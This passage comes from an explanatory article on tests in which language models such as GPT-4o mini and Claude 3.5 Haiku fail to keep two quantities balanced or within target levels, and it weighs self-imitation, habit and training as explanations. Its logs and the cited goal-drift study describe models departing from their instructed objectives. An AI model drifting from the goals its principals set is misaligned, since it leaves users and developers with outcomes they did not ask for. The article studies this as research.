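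The printed log for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows milder behavior. The model gave each level only 0 or 7 units at a time, but both levels stayed within 15 units of their targets. Even if the model makes no mistake, random fluctuations can push a level a few units above its range, and the level then falls only with time.

### Two totals to keep in balance

The third task sets no level for either quantity. The target is a balance between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. Raising a total from T to T′ earns

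log<sub>1.01</sub>(T′ / T),

which is the number of 1% increases it takes to get from one to the other. A penalty grows with the gap between the totals.

In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the totals for A and B almost equal after seven steps, at 149 and 151. From step 11 it gave all ten units to A, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. Giving the last ten units to B would have earned 6.3 points instead of 0.94 and reduced the imbalance penalty from 460 to 450, so the model lost about 15 points at that step by repeating its choice.

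Pihlakas and Kuriakose then added a sentence to the prompt saying it is beneficial to balance the totals. Their forum post with Datta Gupta calls the resulting improvement notable but gives no figures, and some trials still failed. In one, GPT-4o mini began with an even split of 5 and 5, moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10 at step 6. It kept that split for the rest of the trial.

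With the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a less dramatic but perhaps more instructive way. It alternated between an even split and a split of 6 and 4 in favour of A. This was sensible at first, because A had started 10 units behind. Judging by the totals, A caught up at step 12, but the model kept alternating until step 100, when A was 88 ahead.

### Four explanations, none of them isolated

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may increasingly continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, which they call self-imitation. This explanation fits the logs well because the amounts often form simple number sequences. In the balancing task, the sequence had to stop when one total was getting all ten units, but the two-level task has no such limit. In the potato task, GPT-4o mini repeated the cycle 2, 3, 4 even when the stock was at its maximum of 20.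 Under the regrowth formula, the model could have taken 5 at every step and the stock would still have returned to 20.

One way to test this explanation would be to hide the history, since a model needs only the current level to choose well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tried this on another task, in which models look up numbers and keep a running sum. The models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and showing them only the most recent turns significantly improved their performance. Asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

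A later abstract of *BioBlue* names self-imitation as the main hypothesis, but this does not explain why the models could hold one level but not two, and the abstract leaves that question open. The tasks may differ in more than the number of levels. The printed logs for two levels contain fluctuations from −7 to 5, a wider range than the −5 to 3 stated for one level, so the two-level task was also noisier.

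A second explanation is that models fall back on treating more as better when they are uncertain. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it tells the model to "optimise for the best rewards" and consumption earns a point per unit. But the supply was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units at the first step. GPT-4o mini instead increased its consumption gradually, and in the trial shown in the table it counted down from 10 units to 3 over the last ten steps. Although the level in these trials suggests maximising, the individual choices look more like habit.

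The third explanation is training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models become biased towards extremes when developers train them on several rewards added up with fixed weights. Under such a sum, a model can often score as well by putting everything into one objective as by mixing them. If two objectives each give 1 point per unit, ten units score 10 points however the model divides them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend rewards that level off or fall as a quantity grows. But their own simulations already have rewards like that, and a model that simply added up the rewards it was shown would have chosen the right action in each of the cases worked out above. The bias would therefore have to come from earlier training and persist despite those rewards.

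The BioBlue paper also suggests that long, repetitive sessions may shift a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, and cautiously compares this to boredom or fatigue. It doesn't examine the models' internal states. No experiment varied one suspected cause while holding the others fixed, so the results don't show which explanation is right, and several may be partly right.

### How much the tests establish

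Pihlakas and Kuriakose print selected logs and do not report how often each failure occurred. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that failures begin at different steps and affect different objectives, so averages would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the trials with a runaway level could still be counted. The printed logs with two levels come from three different GPT-4o mini trials, so at least three of the ten trials had a runaway level. The paper reports the same failure for Claude 3.5 Haiku but prints no example.

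The tests are also an imperfect measure of whether a model can keep to an aspiration level. The system prompt mentions a target and a tolerance but never gives the number 100, so the model has to rely on the level and the deviation it sees at each step. The prompt also tells the model to seek rewards, including a consumption reward that rises without limit. A stricter test would remove that reward and tell the model to keep each level between 90 and 110. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask how models would behave if they saw only the state and no rewards.

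Nobody seems to have published results from these simulations for a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the failure persists. There is some reason to expect improvement, because the tested models had to answer with bare numbers, whereas many current models reason before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that in the running-sum experiments, reasoning removed the tendency of errors to lead to further errors, while using a larger model without reasoning did not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that reasoning models could instead be more likely to drift, because they go through more reinforcement learning and often repeat similar steps in their reasoning.

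With the right training, a very small model also seems able to hold a quantity at one level. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that brought a temperature to 25°C from starting points between 12°C and 42°C, then kept it there with little oscillation. In the case study, its temperature curve nearly matched that of a controller with hand-written rules. But this was again a single target, and the older models could already hold one.

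*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports more mixed results for recent models. Agents that managed a simulated hedge fund kept to their stated goal under pressure, but often strayed from it when they took over the history of a weaker agent that had done so. Their goal was to maximise profits, so the experiment did not test whether they could hold a quantity at a set level. It does suggest that developers should be careful when a newer model takes over a long job from an older one, because the newer model could repeat mistakes recorded in the older one's history.

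When the metric is exact, the developer does not have to rely on the model to hold the level. In the two-level task, a program could cap each amount at what would bring its level back to 100, so only random fluctuations could push the level higher. For the doctor's weekly updates, a script could count the pages and reject any version longer than five.
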